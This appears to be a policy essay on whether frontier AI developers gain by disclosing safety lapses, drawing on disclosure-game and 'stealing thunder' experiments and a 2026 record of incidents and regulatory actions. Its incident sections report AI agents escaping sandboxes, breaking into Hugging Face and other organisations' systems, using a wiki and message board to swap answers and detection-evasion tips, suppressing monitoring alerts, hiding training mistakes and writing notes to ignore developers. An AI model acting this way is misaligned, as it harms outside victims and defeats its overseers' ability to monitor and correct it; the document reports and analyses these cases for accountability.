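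The receiver earns 110 points for a correct guess, 90 for a guess that is off by one and about 57 for a guess that is off by two. The sender's earnings depend only on the guess, and higher guesses earn more. The sender earns 110 points if the guess is 5, about 57 if it is 3 and about 17 if it is 2, but loses 29 if it is 1. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher reveals it, and receivers guess 1 whenever they see a blank.

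Jin and colleagues found that senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and that many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a number was hidden. Two later experiments used the same payoffs and got similar results. Sheth's *Disclosure of information under competition* (2019) had 173 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham, some of whom played a version with two competing senders. Farina and Leccese's *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025) had 120 students at the University of Maryland, half of whom played the basic game. Players in both experiments began each new round without being told how the previous one had turned out.

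| | One sender (Maryland) | One sender (Nottingham) | Two senders (Nottingham) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed a 1 | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Revealed a 2 | 29% | 25% | 41% |
| Revealed a 3 | 73% | 71% | 85% |
| Revealed a 4 | 92% | 91% | 98% |
| Revealed a 5 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.23 |

A receiver who thought silence meant nothing would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Receivers guessed about 2.3, so they held silence against the sender, but less than they should have. Senders gained by hiding a 1 or a 2 and lost by hiding anything higher. The senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment seem to have understood this, because their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. If the audiences of frontier developers behave similarly, a developer does better to admit a minor lapse and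 hide a serious one.

According to Farina and Leccese's summary of the earlier experiment, disclosure rose over time when players got feedback on the result of each round, and came close to complete when they also swapped roles. The public gets much less feedback about AI developers. If a developer successfully hides a lapse, people don't learn that they judged the developer too favorably.

Gullible receivers explain only part of the silence. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) in which some senders kept quiet even though the receiver was a computer and couldn't be naive. They also cite King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003), whose experiments sometimes gave the sender no information, as in Dye's 1985 model. The results broadly matched the theory.

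Farina and Leccese added their own version of the game, in which the other half of their senders had two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. These senders revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, about double the 16.5% in the basic game. They apparently expected a hidden number to look more suspicious beside a revealed one. They predicted that receivers would guess 1.75 on average in that case, compared with 1.97 when they revealed nothing. But receivers didn't become more suspicious. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, which was higher than in the basic game.

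In 37% of rounds, senders revealed only one number, and in 87% of those cases they hid the lower number or one of two equal numbers. This resembles a developer that publishes only its better test results. Receivers were far more trusting than the buyers in Milgrom's model. Senders disclosed extra information because they feared a reaction that never happened. Developers could make the opposite mistake and stay silent because they overestimate how harshly people will judge an admission.

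### A candid sender next to a silent one

Sheth's two-sender version is the closest of these experiments to a market in which one developer discloses and its rival doesn't. The receiver sees both senders' decisions side by side, guesses both numbers and picks a preferred sender. A computer then selects one sender, with a 75% chance of selecting the preferred one and a 25% chance of selecting the other. Only the selected sender earns anything.

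About 97% of the time, receivers preferred a sender who revealed a number to one who stayed silent. Even senders who revealed a 2 won 74 of 78 such contests. Senders seem to have anticipated this, since they revealed 2s, 3s and 4s significantly more often than senders without a competitor. They still hid nearly all their 1s, partly because a sender with a revealed 1 would lose points if the computer selected it.

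The payoffs explain much of this result, which makes it less encouraging for candid developers than it looks. Sheth paid receivers for accuracy, so a receiver who knew that a number was 1 earned as much as one who knew that it was 5. Customers of AI companies want a good model, and an accurate opinion of a bad one is of little use to them. The experiment shows that people prefer certainty when they are paid for it, but not that they would choose a company with a known lapse over one that has said nothing.

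In Sheth's game, receivers guessed no lower about a silent sender's number when the other sender had revealed a number than when both had stayed silent. One developer's candour may therefore do little to make its silent rival look worse. But the two numbers in the game were independent, whereas AI developers train their models in similar ways and often have the same faults. Customers who read about a fault at one developer have more reason to suspect the others than Sheth's receivers had to suspect a silent sender.

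Competition may even make audiences less careful. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that competing sellers disclosed more but that buyers became more naive, which cancelled out the benefit to buyers. Merely describing the situation as competitive changed how buyers behaved. A companion paper, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025), suggests by contrast that buyers' scepticism sometimes adjusts appropriately, and that naivety may be less frequent when real-world features prompt scrutiny. Frontier AI is both highly competitive and heavily scrutinised, so it is hard to say which result applies.

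### Confessing before others tell

In the disclosure games, the hidden number involves no victims and nobody uncovers it. Psychologists have studied cases in which someone does uncover the hidden information. They use the term "stealing thunder" for when a person reveals bad news about themselves, or a lawyer reveals it about a client in court, before an opponent can.

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, used two simulated trials to test the effect of revealing damaging evidence about one's own side before the opponent does. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. Damaging evidence about the defendant was either absent, raised by the prosecutor, or raised by the defence and then repeated by the prosecutor. In the second, 148 students heard a negligence case in which the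 damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's key witness. It was either absent, raised by the other side's lawyer, or revealed by the witness. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it hurt raised it first. A statistical analysis of possible causes suggested that raising it first made that side more credible, which in turn affected the verdict.

In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams found that lawyers' tactic of revealing bad news themselves worked on mock jurors even when the lawyer didn't play down the evidence. This suggests that softening the news doesn't fully explain the result.

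Later experiments studied companies and public figures rather than courtroom cases. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), a company's early confession helped when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A frontier developer can't count on its audience being unaware, because competitors have a strong incentive to point out its motives, as OpenAI's chief executive did with the "fear-based marketing" remark about Anthropic.

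The content of a confession also matters. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, told 201 Canadian undergraduates about an invented politician, Brian Wallace, whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some participants learned this from an oversight committee and others from Wallace. In some versions Wallace also explained why he was confessing, how his team had found the problem, or both. Participants rated him from 1 to 9 on several qualities.

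The researchers pooled this experiment with five others, some of which featured a doctor who had committed malpractice. Both kinds of explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert. An AI developer that explains how it discovered a botched safety test may therefore persuade a bank that it is honest, but the bank also wants to know whether the developer is competent.

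The study's checks on its materials suggest that people easily overlook a bare confession. Participants rated their agreement that somebody other than Wallace had revealed the problem. The average was 6.75 out of 9 among those who read the committee's announcement, and still 5.35 among those who read Wallace's plain confession. Participants also gave him little credit for having thought about the morality of the case when he simply confessed. His average rating on that was 4.93, compared with 4.68 when the committee exposed him and 6.28 when he explained why he had come forward.

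A developer could apply this with fairly little effort by saying how it found a lapse and why it is reporting it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that this kind of explanation can be given early, when the facts about the wrongdoing may still be uncertain. The explanation helps only if it is flattering. If a developer found the problem by luck, or confessed because an employee threatened to go to the press, giving those details could make things worse.

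### Exposure is the wrong comparison for a developer

Most stealing-thunder experiments compare people who confess with people whom others expose. A developer deciding whether to disclose also faces a third possibility: it says nothing and nobody ever finds out. To know whether confessing is worthwhile, it needs to compare all three outcomes.

The break-even exposure risk is the harm from confessing divided by the harm from being exposed, with both measured against staying silent and never being found out. The developer in the earlier example loses 10 by disclosing and 25 if outsiders uncover the lapse, so its break-even risk is 40%.

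An experiment that leaves out lasting silence would measure only the gap of 15 between the loss from confession and the loss from exposure. That gap is the penalty for delay, and it cannot show how large the disclosure penalty is at a given exposure risk. If the losses are 2 for confession and 17 for exposure, confessing is worthwhile once the risk of exposure passes 12%. If they are 40 and 55, the risk has to pass 73%.

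Williams and colleagues included a version in which the evidence never came up, which makes their design more useful here than most. Their main result is that confession reduces the damage, but a defendant who confesses may still be worse off than one whose secret never comes out. Trial lawyers can often ignore this possibility because the other side already has the evidence. The corporate experiment in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) varied the timing of the news, the company's transparency and its follow-up actions, but the crisis became public in all eight versions.

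### AI companies and their audiences

No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge an AI company that admits a safety lapse, either on its own or compared with a silent competitor. The closest recent work, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), instead surveyed 960 people in the United States, who read scenarios based on real AI incidents and answered questions about what could go wrong and who should deal with it. The results suggest that people can be good at using AI tools while knowing little about the potentially harmful ways companies develop them. People can't hold a developer's silence against it if they don't know there was anything to report. This applies especially to process errors, such as accidentally training a model on its own reasoning, which few customers have heard of.

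A useful experiment would describe the same lapse at two developers and vary whether each one disclosed it, kept it secret, or stayed silent until someone else found out. Participants would choose which company to buy from, and the researchers would pay them according to the quality of what they bought, which would avoid the problem with Sheth's payoffs. The control group for the secret lapse would have to hear nothing about it.

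Even that experiment would be about ordinary consumers, and the audiences that matter most to frontier developers are regulators, corporate customers and investors. Sheth offers a little evidence against assuming that these professionals would be more sceptical of silence than students are. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test were more likely to reveal their numbers as senders, but they were not significantly more sceptical as receivers. Receivers guessed lower if they had a stronger tendency to return good or bad treatment in kind, perhaps because they wanted to punish senders for hiding something. A regulator can also demand the records, which no receiver in these games could do.

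Sheth also matched receivers with different senders in every round to limit the effect of reputation. Real developers deal with the same officials and large customers for years. These repeated dealings could favour candour, because a customer that catches a developer hiding one lapse will probably distrust its later silences. They could also favour secrecy, because a developer that reports every lapse builds up a long public record of failures while a rival that reports nothing has none.

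## What AI developers have disclosed since 2024, and how it came out

Anthropic and OpenAI have each accumulated a public record of failures since 2024, most of it during 2026. Google's record is much shorter, and Meta and xAI don't appear to have volunteered anything comparable. Developers chose to publish some of these cases themselves, while victims, groups of researchers or newspapers revealed others first.

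### Admissions of breaking a framework

The clearest noncompliance report dates from October 2024. Anthropic had spent a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it reviewed whether it had kept to the rules. On the page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- The policy called for new evaluations every three months, and the latest round finished three days late.
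- Some evaluations left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested without them can look less dangerous than it is.
- In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale.
- Anthropic had swapped the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy for ones it thought better. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should have amended the policy first.

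Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal. It changed the policy in response to three of them, doubling the interval between evaluations to six months, resolving the ambiguity about the autonomy tests, and adding a note about the buffer, which its methods couldn't predict with confidence. For the missing techniques, it changed its practice and began tracking such gaps.

No law required this admission, and Anthropic seems to have made it without outside pressure. But Anthropic risked little by admitting to a three-day delay that harmed no one, and the cost-of-disclosure models predict that a company will volunteer this sort of lapse. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it had released a model without the promised safeguards. No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable list of its breaches.

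Anthropic also has a "Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy" for reports made inside the company. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the policy sets out how people working for Anthropic can report suspected breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update that added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic still decides whether to tell anyone outside the company about a reported breach.

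In April 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a little more access by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. A reviewer could spot a breach that the company had missed or played down.

### Errors in training

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed about 8% of a model's chains of thought in training. The disclosure appeared in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published under the latest version of the company's framework. Unlike a stand-alone admission, it followed from an earlier commitment: Anthropic had agreed to publish risk reports before it knew what they would contain, and leaving out the error would have made this one misleading.

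The error affected training tasks in office work, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how the models reason. The company also reported errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security, and said together they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

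Redwood Research identified two earlier exposures that Anthropic had disclosed in its own documents. One affected Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't decided how much it cared about avoiding the practice. The other was a separate fault in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of training samples. Redwood estimated that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error when it first occurred.

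In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of pressure. The following month, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect such errors, run it on past training, and found that automated graders had been able to read several models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training samples.

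Well-informed outsiders had taken OpenAI's silence as a sign of a clean record. OpenAI itself probably didn't know otherwise until it ran the scan.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its notice and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. It still left some things out, including the models' total amount of training, which is commercially sensitive. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether 1.5% is a little training or a lot. Redwood said OpenAI's reassurance would seem very reasonable to a reader who assumed the missing facts were favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to one who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people. Buyers in Milgrom's model always take the suspicious view, but this expert reviewer mostly relied on the evidence he had and gave OpenAI credit for it.

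### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI made two admissions about its models' behaviour in the same week of July 2026. The less well-known one was that an internal model built to work alone for long periods had got around the restrictions on its environment. OpenAI had paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored access. thezvi, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, called this "one hell of a candid report". According to the newsletter, OpenAI kept the report off its official social media account for fear that it would look like hype, which is an odd but plausible reason.

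Part of the evidence was already public. The model had posted a result, against its instructions, to a public contest for training a small language model quickly. Other contestants built six later record-setting entries on that result, presumably without knowing that it came from an escape.

The Hugging Face break-in had a longer history. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

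- **12 May.** During training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store, which they later turned into a message board.
- **Late May.** An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **4–8 July.** The agents' activity knocked out the store. Security staff repaired it, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.
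- **11 July.** Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **19–21 July.** An alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents. They connected them to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI told the public the day after that.

OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day of recognising that the models were its own, five days after the victim did and about eight weeks after OpenAI first saw the behaviour. OpenAI attributes the eight-week delay to failures to look and to pass on warnings. The monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

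In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, so the company might have worked out what had happened without Hugging Face's announcement. It is unclear whether it would then have published its findings. By 21 July Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly OpenAI responds to near-certain exposure than of its willingness to volunteer bad news.

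The full account followed on 26 August, together with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI had set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to roughly the week of the breach.

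### Anthropic searches its own tests

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's admission. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm left them connected.

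The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents within two days. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected anything. Without Anthropic's search, the intrusions would quite possibly still be unknown.

Publishing after OpenAI gave Anthropic the advantage of being able to compare the two cases. It commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own case differed: its models had used an open connection, while OpenAI's had broken out, and Anthropic had found the problem through its own review. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend.

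Anthropic took a harsher view in a later assessment, concluding that the models had been prone to misread evidence that they were on the real internet and willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. It rated these cases as more serious than similar behaviour it had reported when releasing earlier models. Anthropic had published its first account within a week of the discovery, and a company that publishes that quickly will sometimes have to correct itself, but Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the milder reading.

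### The German wiki

OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki episode until outsiders had found it. In late August, two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found a little-used wiki for programmers while searching the web for signs of unauthorised AI activity. AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to it, beginning in May, and had used it to swap answers and ways of avoiding detection. Reuters first reported the episode on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026).

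The researchers had to work out whose agents these were. About half had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also visited the site repeatedly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. This suggests that somebody at the company noticed the activity and shut it down.

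Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed the episode after the story appeared but, according to Nolan, did not say when the company had learned of it. It denied a separate claim that its lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation. A spokesperson said that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and wouldn't have belonged in a report on it.

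That last point is reasonable, but if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI may well have known about the wiki on 26 August, when it published a long account of agents using a message board to cheat on tests. The account did not mention the wiki, though the two incidents were similar. Two members of Congress had also asked whether there were other cases like Hugging Face, and one of them, Rep. Pat Ryan, said that OpenAI had refused to answer.

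The wiki case also shows why exposure takes time even when the evidence is public. A moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, more than two months before the story broke. Hugging Face had likewise spotted an intruder before anyone publicly tied it to OpenAI. Outsiders have to notice the activity, recognise it as the work of AI agents and then trace it to a company, and they can fail at any step.

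Once volunteers knew what to look for, they began finding more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites. The man who hosts six of the affected wikis said OpenAI had not contacted him, and the company did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting the sites' owners.

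### The reports of September and October

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters story. The earliest was from the previous October. In that incident and another in January, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. In another, an unreleased model wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 such notes among the model's working notes. A research lead at the company told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards.

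OpenAI's August report had already covered one of the six, in which agents exchanged messages through the internal software store. Most of the others had left few traces that an outsider could have found. For example, nobody searching the web would have learned that a model had tried to hide its mistakes during training.

Anthropic published its own collection in October, including the 20 visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Here too some outsiders already knew, because Anthropic had told the agencies involved.

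### Who spoke first

The table brings the main cases together. Where possible, it separates the time since the lapse from the time since the developer discovered it.

| Made public | Lapse | First to reveal it | Delay | Legal duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic: shortfalls against its framework | Anthropic | Up to a year | None |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: reasoning exposed in training | Anthropic | More than eight weeks | None known |
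| May 2026 | OpenAI: reasoning graded in training | OpenAI | Unclear, but after the models' release | None known |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | Ten days; one day after OpenAI made the connection | To EU regulators |
| July 2026 | Anthropic: access to three organisations' systems | Anthropic | About three months; six days after discovery | Possibly to EU regulators |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: German wiki | Outside researchers | More than three months; reportedly weeks after discovery | Possibly to EU regulators |
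| September 2026 | OpenAI: six model incidents | OpenAI | Up to 11 months | None known |
| October 2026 | Anthropic: visa applications, police tip and others | Anthropic | At least two months for the tip | Unclear |
| 2026 | Google: access to three companies' systems | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry | Nearly two months | Unclear |

No law appears to have required the developer to tell the public in any of these cases. Nolan reports that no US law covered incidents like the wiki. The EU's rules may have covered it, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, though it wouldn't say when. But those reports go to regulators rather than the public, and The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any category in the EU's code of practice.

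Developers were the first to reveal six of the nine cases in the table, or seven counting Google's. They revealed every breach of a framework and every error in training, but outsiders can't see those lapses. If a developer skips an evaluation and says nothing, the case never enters the table. The table would therefore show a perfect rate of self-disclosure for this kind of lapse whether developers admitted all of them or one in fifty.

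Intrusions and stray posts are more informative because outsiders can sometimes find them. Anthropic's disclosure of its three intrusions is the best example of a developer volunteering something that others had missed. OpenAI's wiki is the best example of outsiders finding something the developer had not volunteered, and Google's case is closer to OpenAI's.

Most of the delay usually came before the developer understood what had happened, as with Anthropic's intrusions and the Hugging Face breach. The wiki may be an exception, since OpenAI seems to have known about it for weeks.

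### Silence at other developers

*Deviant Machines* classifies 18 incidents from 2026, drawn mainly from work at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A count of incidents per company would partly measure how much each company had chosen to disclose, so Google, Meta and xAI could look more careful than OpenAI and Anthropic simply because they have published less.

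As in Dye's 1985 model, when a developer discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has no lapse to report, is hiding one, or hasn't noticed one. OpenAI, for example, hadn't noticed its lapse before it scanned for graded reasoning.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 out of 100 developers have had a lapse, 30 of them find it, and 15 of those publish it. Of the 85 silent developers, 40 have nothing to report, 30 don't know about their lapse, and 15 are hiding it. A silent developer therefore has a 53% chance of having had a lapse, but only an 18% chance of hiding one.

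If better monitoring lets 54 of the 60 developers with a lapse find it, and half of those still publish, 73 developers are silent and 27 of them are hiding a lapse. The chance that a silent developer has had a lapse falls from 53% to 45%, but the chance that it is concealing one doubles to 37%. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask what a company has found when they know it monitors its models closely.

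The number of runs a developer checks matters as much as the number of incidents it finds. Anthropic reported finding intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. A developer that reports no intrusions without saying how many runs it checked tells outsiders very little. Even Anthropic's figure was too low, because its first scan missed an incident.

Outside testing avoids some of this, because a tester can run the same test on different companies' models and publish the results even if the companies would not have. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Agents built on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to *Deviant Machines*. An independent laboratory also found that as early as March, agents given ordinary data-retrieval tasks had probed public data services for weaknesses when the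 normal route failed. Because such tests examine how models behave, they can't show whether a developer skipped an evaluation or released a model without the safeguards it had promised.

### Whether one disclosure led to another

The strongest evidence is Anthropic's explanation that it began its July review because of OpenAI's admission. At a minimum, OpenAI's disclosure led a rival to search for a fault it would probably have missed otherwise. Such benefits to others make disclosure a collective good.

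It is less clear that OpenAI's candour made Anthropic more willing to publish what it found. Before the search, exposure was unlikely, since neither of the organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. The search made it more likely, because Anthropic then had to warn the victims, and any of them could have gone to the press. Anthropic could still have warned them privately and hoped they would stay quiet, so reassurance from OpenAI's example may have played some part in its decision to publish. Its list of differences from OpenAI's case suggests that it saw the comparison as helpful.

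Anthropic and OpenAI admitted to the same fault involving reasoning in training, about a month apart. The timing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's problem prompted OpenAI to check or OpenAI built its detection system for its own reasons.

In September the pressure on OpenAI came from outsiders. After the wiki story, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo. It then disclosed the six new cases. Fear of being caught would explain why it disclosed incidents that happened on public websites, where volunteers were now searching, but it explains less well why OpenAI described misbehaviour inside its own training runs. A wish to repair its reputation after the wiki story seems a more likely reason for those disclosures.

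Some developers also clearly failed to follow others' example. In July Anthropic publicly urged other laboratories to review their own tests. If its staff's accounts are accurate, OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki through August, even though a rival had just volunteered such news. Google waited for a journalist's call. Meta and xAI knew of the same examples and don't appear to have published anything similar, but it is not publicly known whether they ran the searches.

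## What happened to the developers that disclosed

Between August and November 2026, US officials investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, demanded records from both and sued OpenAI. No similar action against Google, Meta or xAI over a model incident appears to be public. This record fits the idea that disclosure brings scrutiny that silent rivals escape, but it fits about as well if officials were pursuing the companies whose models had broken into other people's computers.

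### Investigations, subpoenas and lawsuits

State attorneys general acted first. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 15 Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the breach, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026). The demand covered notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and issued a subpoena, according to *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026).

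Both moves came before OpenAI published its full account of the breach on 26 August, so neither was a reaction to it. OpenAI's short admission in July did identify the culprit, but Hugging Face was already tracing the attack, and the attorneys general would probably have reached OpenAI anyway.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reportedly investigating the breach by early September, according to The Next Web. On 1 October Bonta revealed that he had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models, as Law360 reported in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The state sued on 16 November. It is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit also seeks civil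 penalties and appears to be the first by a US state over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises reports by the Guardian and the BBC.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

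Whether quieter developers received the same demands is only partly clear. When the FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, it said it was also looking at other AI companies but did not name them. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had received document subpoenas by 26 October, though the agency planned to send more. The FTC had also demanded testimony from people at other, unnamed companies, so staff at Google, Meta or xAI may be among the witnesses. Officials can also investigate for a long time without saying so, as the FTC did.

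The table compares the five developers' public records up to mid-November 2026. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State investigation or lawsuit over a model incident | Yes | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| FTC demand for documents | Yes | Yes | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
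| FTC demand for testimony | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Questions from members of Congress about an incident | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| Grade for information sharing | B− | B+ | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall safety grade | C | C+ | C | D+ | F |

The FTC seems to have started its investigation before the disclosures. According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), the investigation predates OpenAI's July admission, so the admission didn't cause it. Disclosures may still have influenced what the agency asked for and whom it asked first. The FTC sent its document demands five days after a White House task force on AI, co-chaired by FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, reacted angrily to a report from Anthropic.

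### OpenAI's reports in California's lawsuit

Bonta's lawsuit is the clearest case of an official using a developer's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta could not have cited the same findings against a rival that had kept them private.

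These disclosures strengthened the case but probably didn't cause it, since Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI by 1 October. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of secrecy, arguing that the full extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI's silence about the German wiki probably weakened its position on this point.

Bonta also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. A developer can reduce its risk of being accused of deception by promising less, without hiding any lapses. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, with some citing their competitors as a reason. If courts treat broken safety promises as deception, developers will have another reason to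 make vague promises.

OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. If rivals have the same problem and avoided a lawsuit by keeping quiet, then OpenAI was penalised for disclosing it. But Anthropic had also published an account of its models breaking into other organisations' systems, and California didn't sue Anthropic, so disclosing such an incident is evidently not enough to prompt a lawsuit. The seriousness of the breach, or how it became public, probably mattered too.

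### Three routes to publicity

The heaviest response followed the Hugging Face breach, the incident that the victim revealed. The breach led to the 15-state demand, the Alabama investigation and the California lawsuit. According to Walker, a public interest law group also sued OpenAI over it on 29 September, accusing the company of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice".

When outsiders revealed the wiki episode after weeks of silence, the reaction was mostly political. Rep. Pat Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, as Nolan reported. No official appears to have sued or subpoenaed OpenAI over the wiki alone, perhaps because the agents did little damage there.

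But OpenAI's silence damaged the credibility of its earlier disclosure. The wiki story revived criticism of the outside review of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had published as a sign of openness. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that the company's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. Rep. Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the review. A developer that hides one lapse may therefore get less credit for disclosing another.

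A lawsuit also drew on journalists' discoveries. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. Two days later Florida's attorney general cited the report when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI.

Responses to self-reported lapses varied widely. Anthropic's 2024 list of ways it had fallen short of its framework, and both companies' admissions about training errors, don't appear to have led to any official action. These lapses had no outside victims, and the 2024 ones were minor, so they suggest only that admitting small lapses has few consequences. Nobody knows how officials would treat a developer that admitted to releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards it had promised.

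The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced nine days apart in July offer a better test of whether early self-reporting earns milder treatment. The states pursued OpenAI but, as far as the public record shows, not Anthropic, which had found its incidents itself. However, only OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, and OpenAI's breach was already national news. Any of these differences could explain why the states treated Anthropic more mildly.

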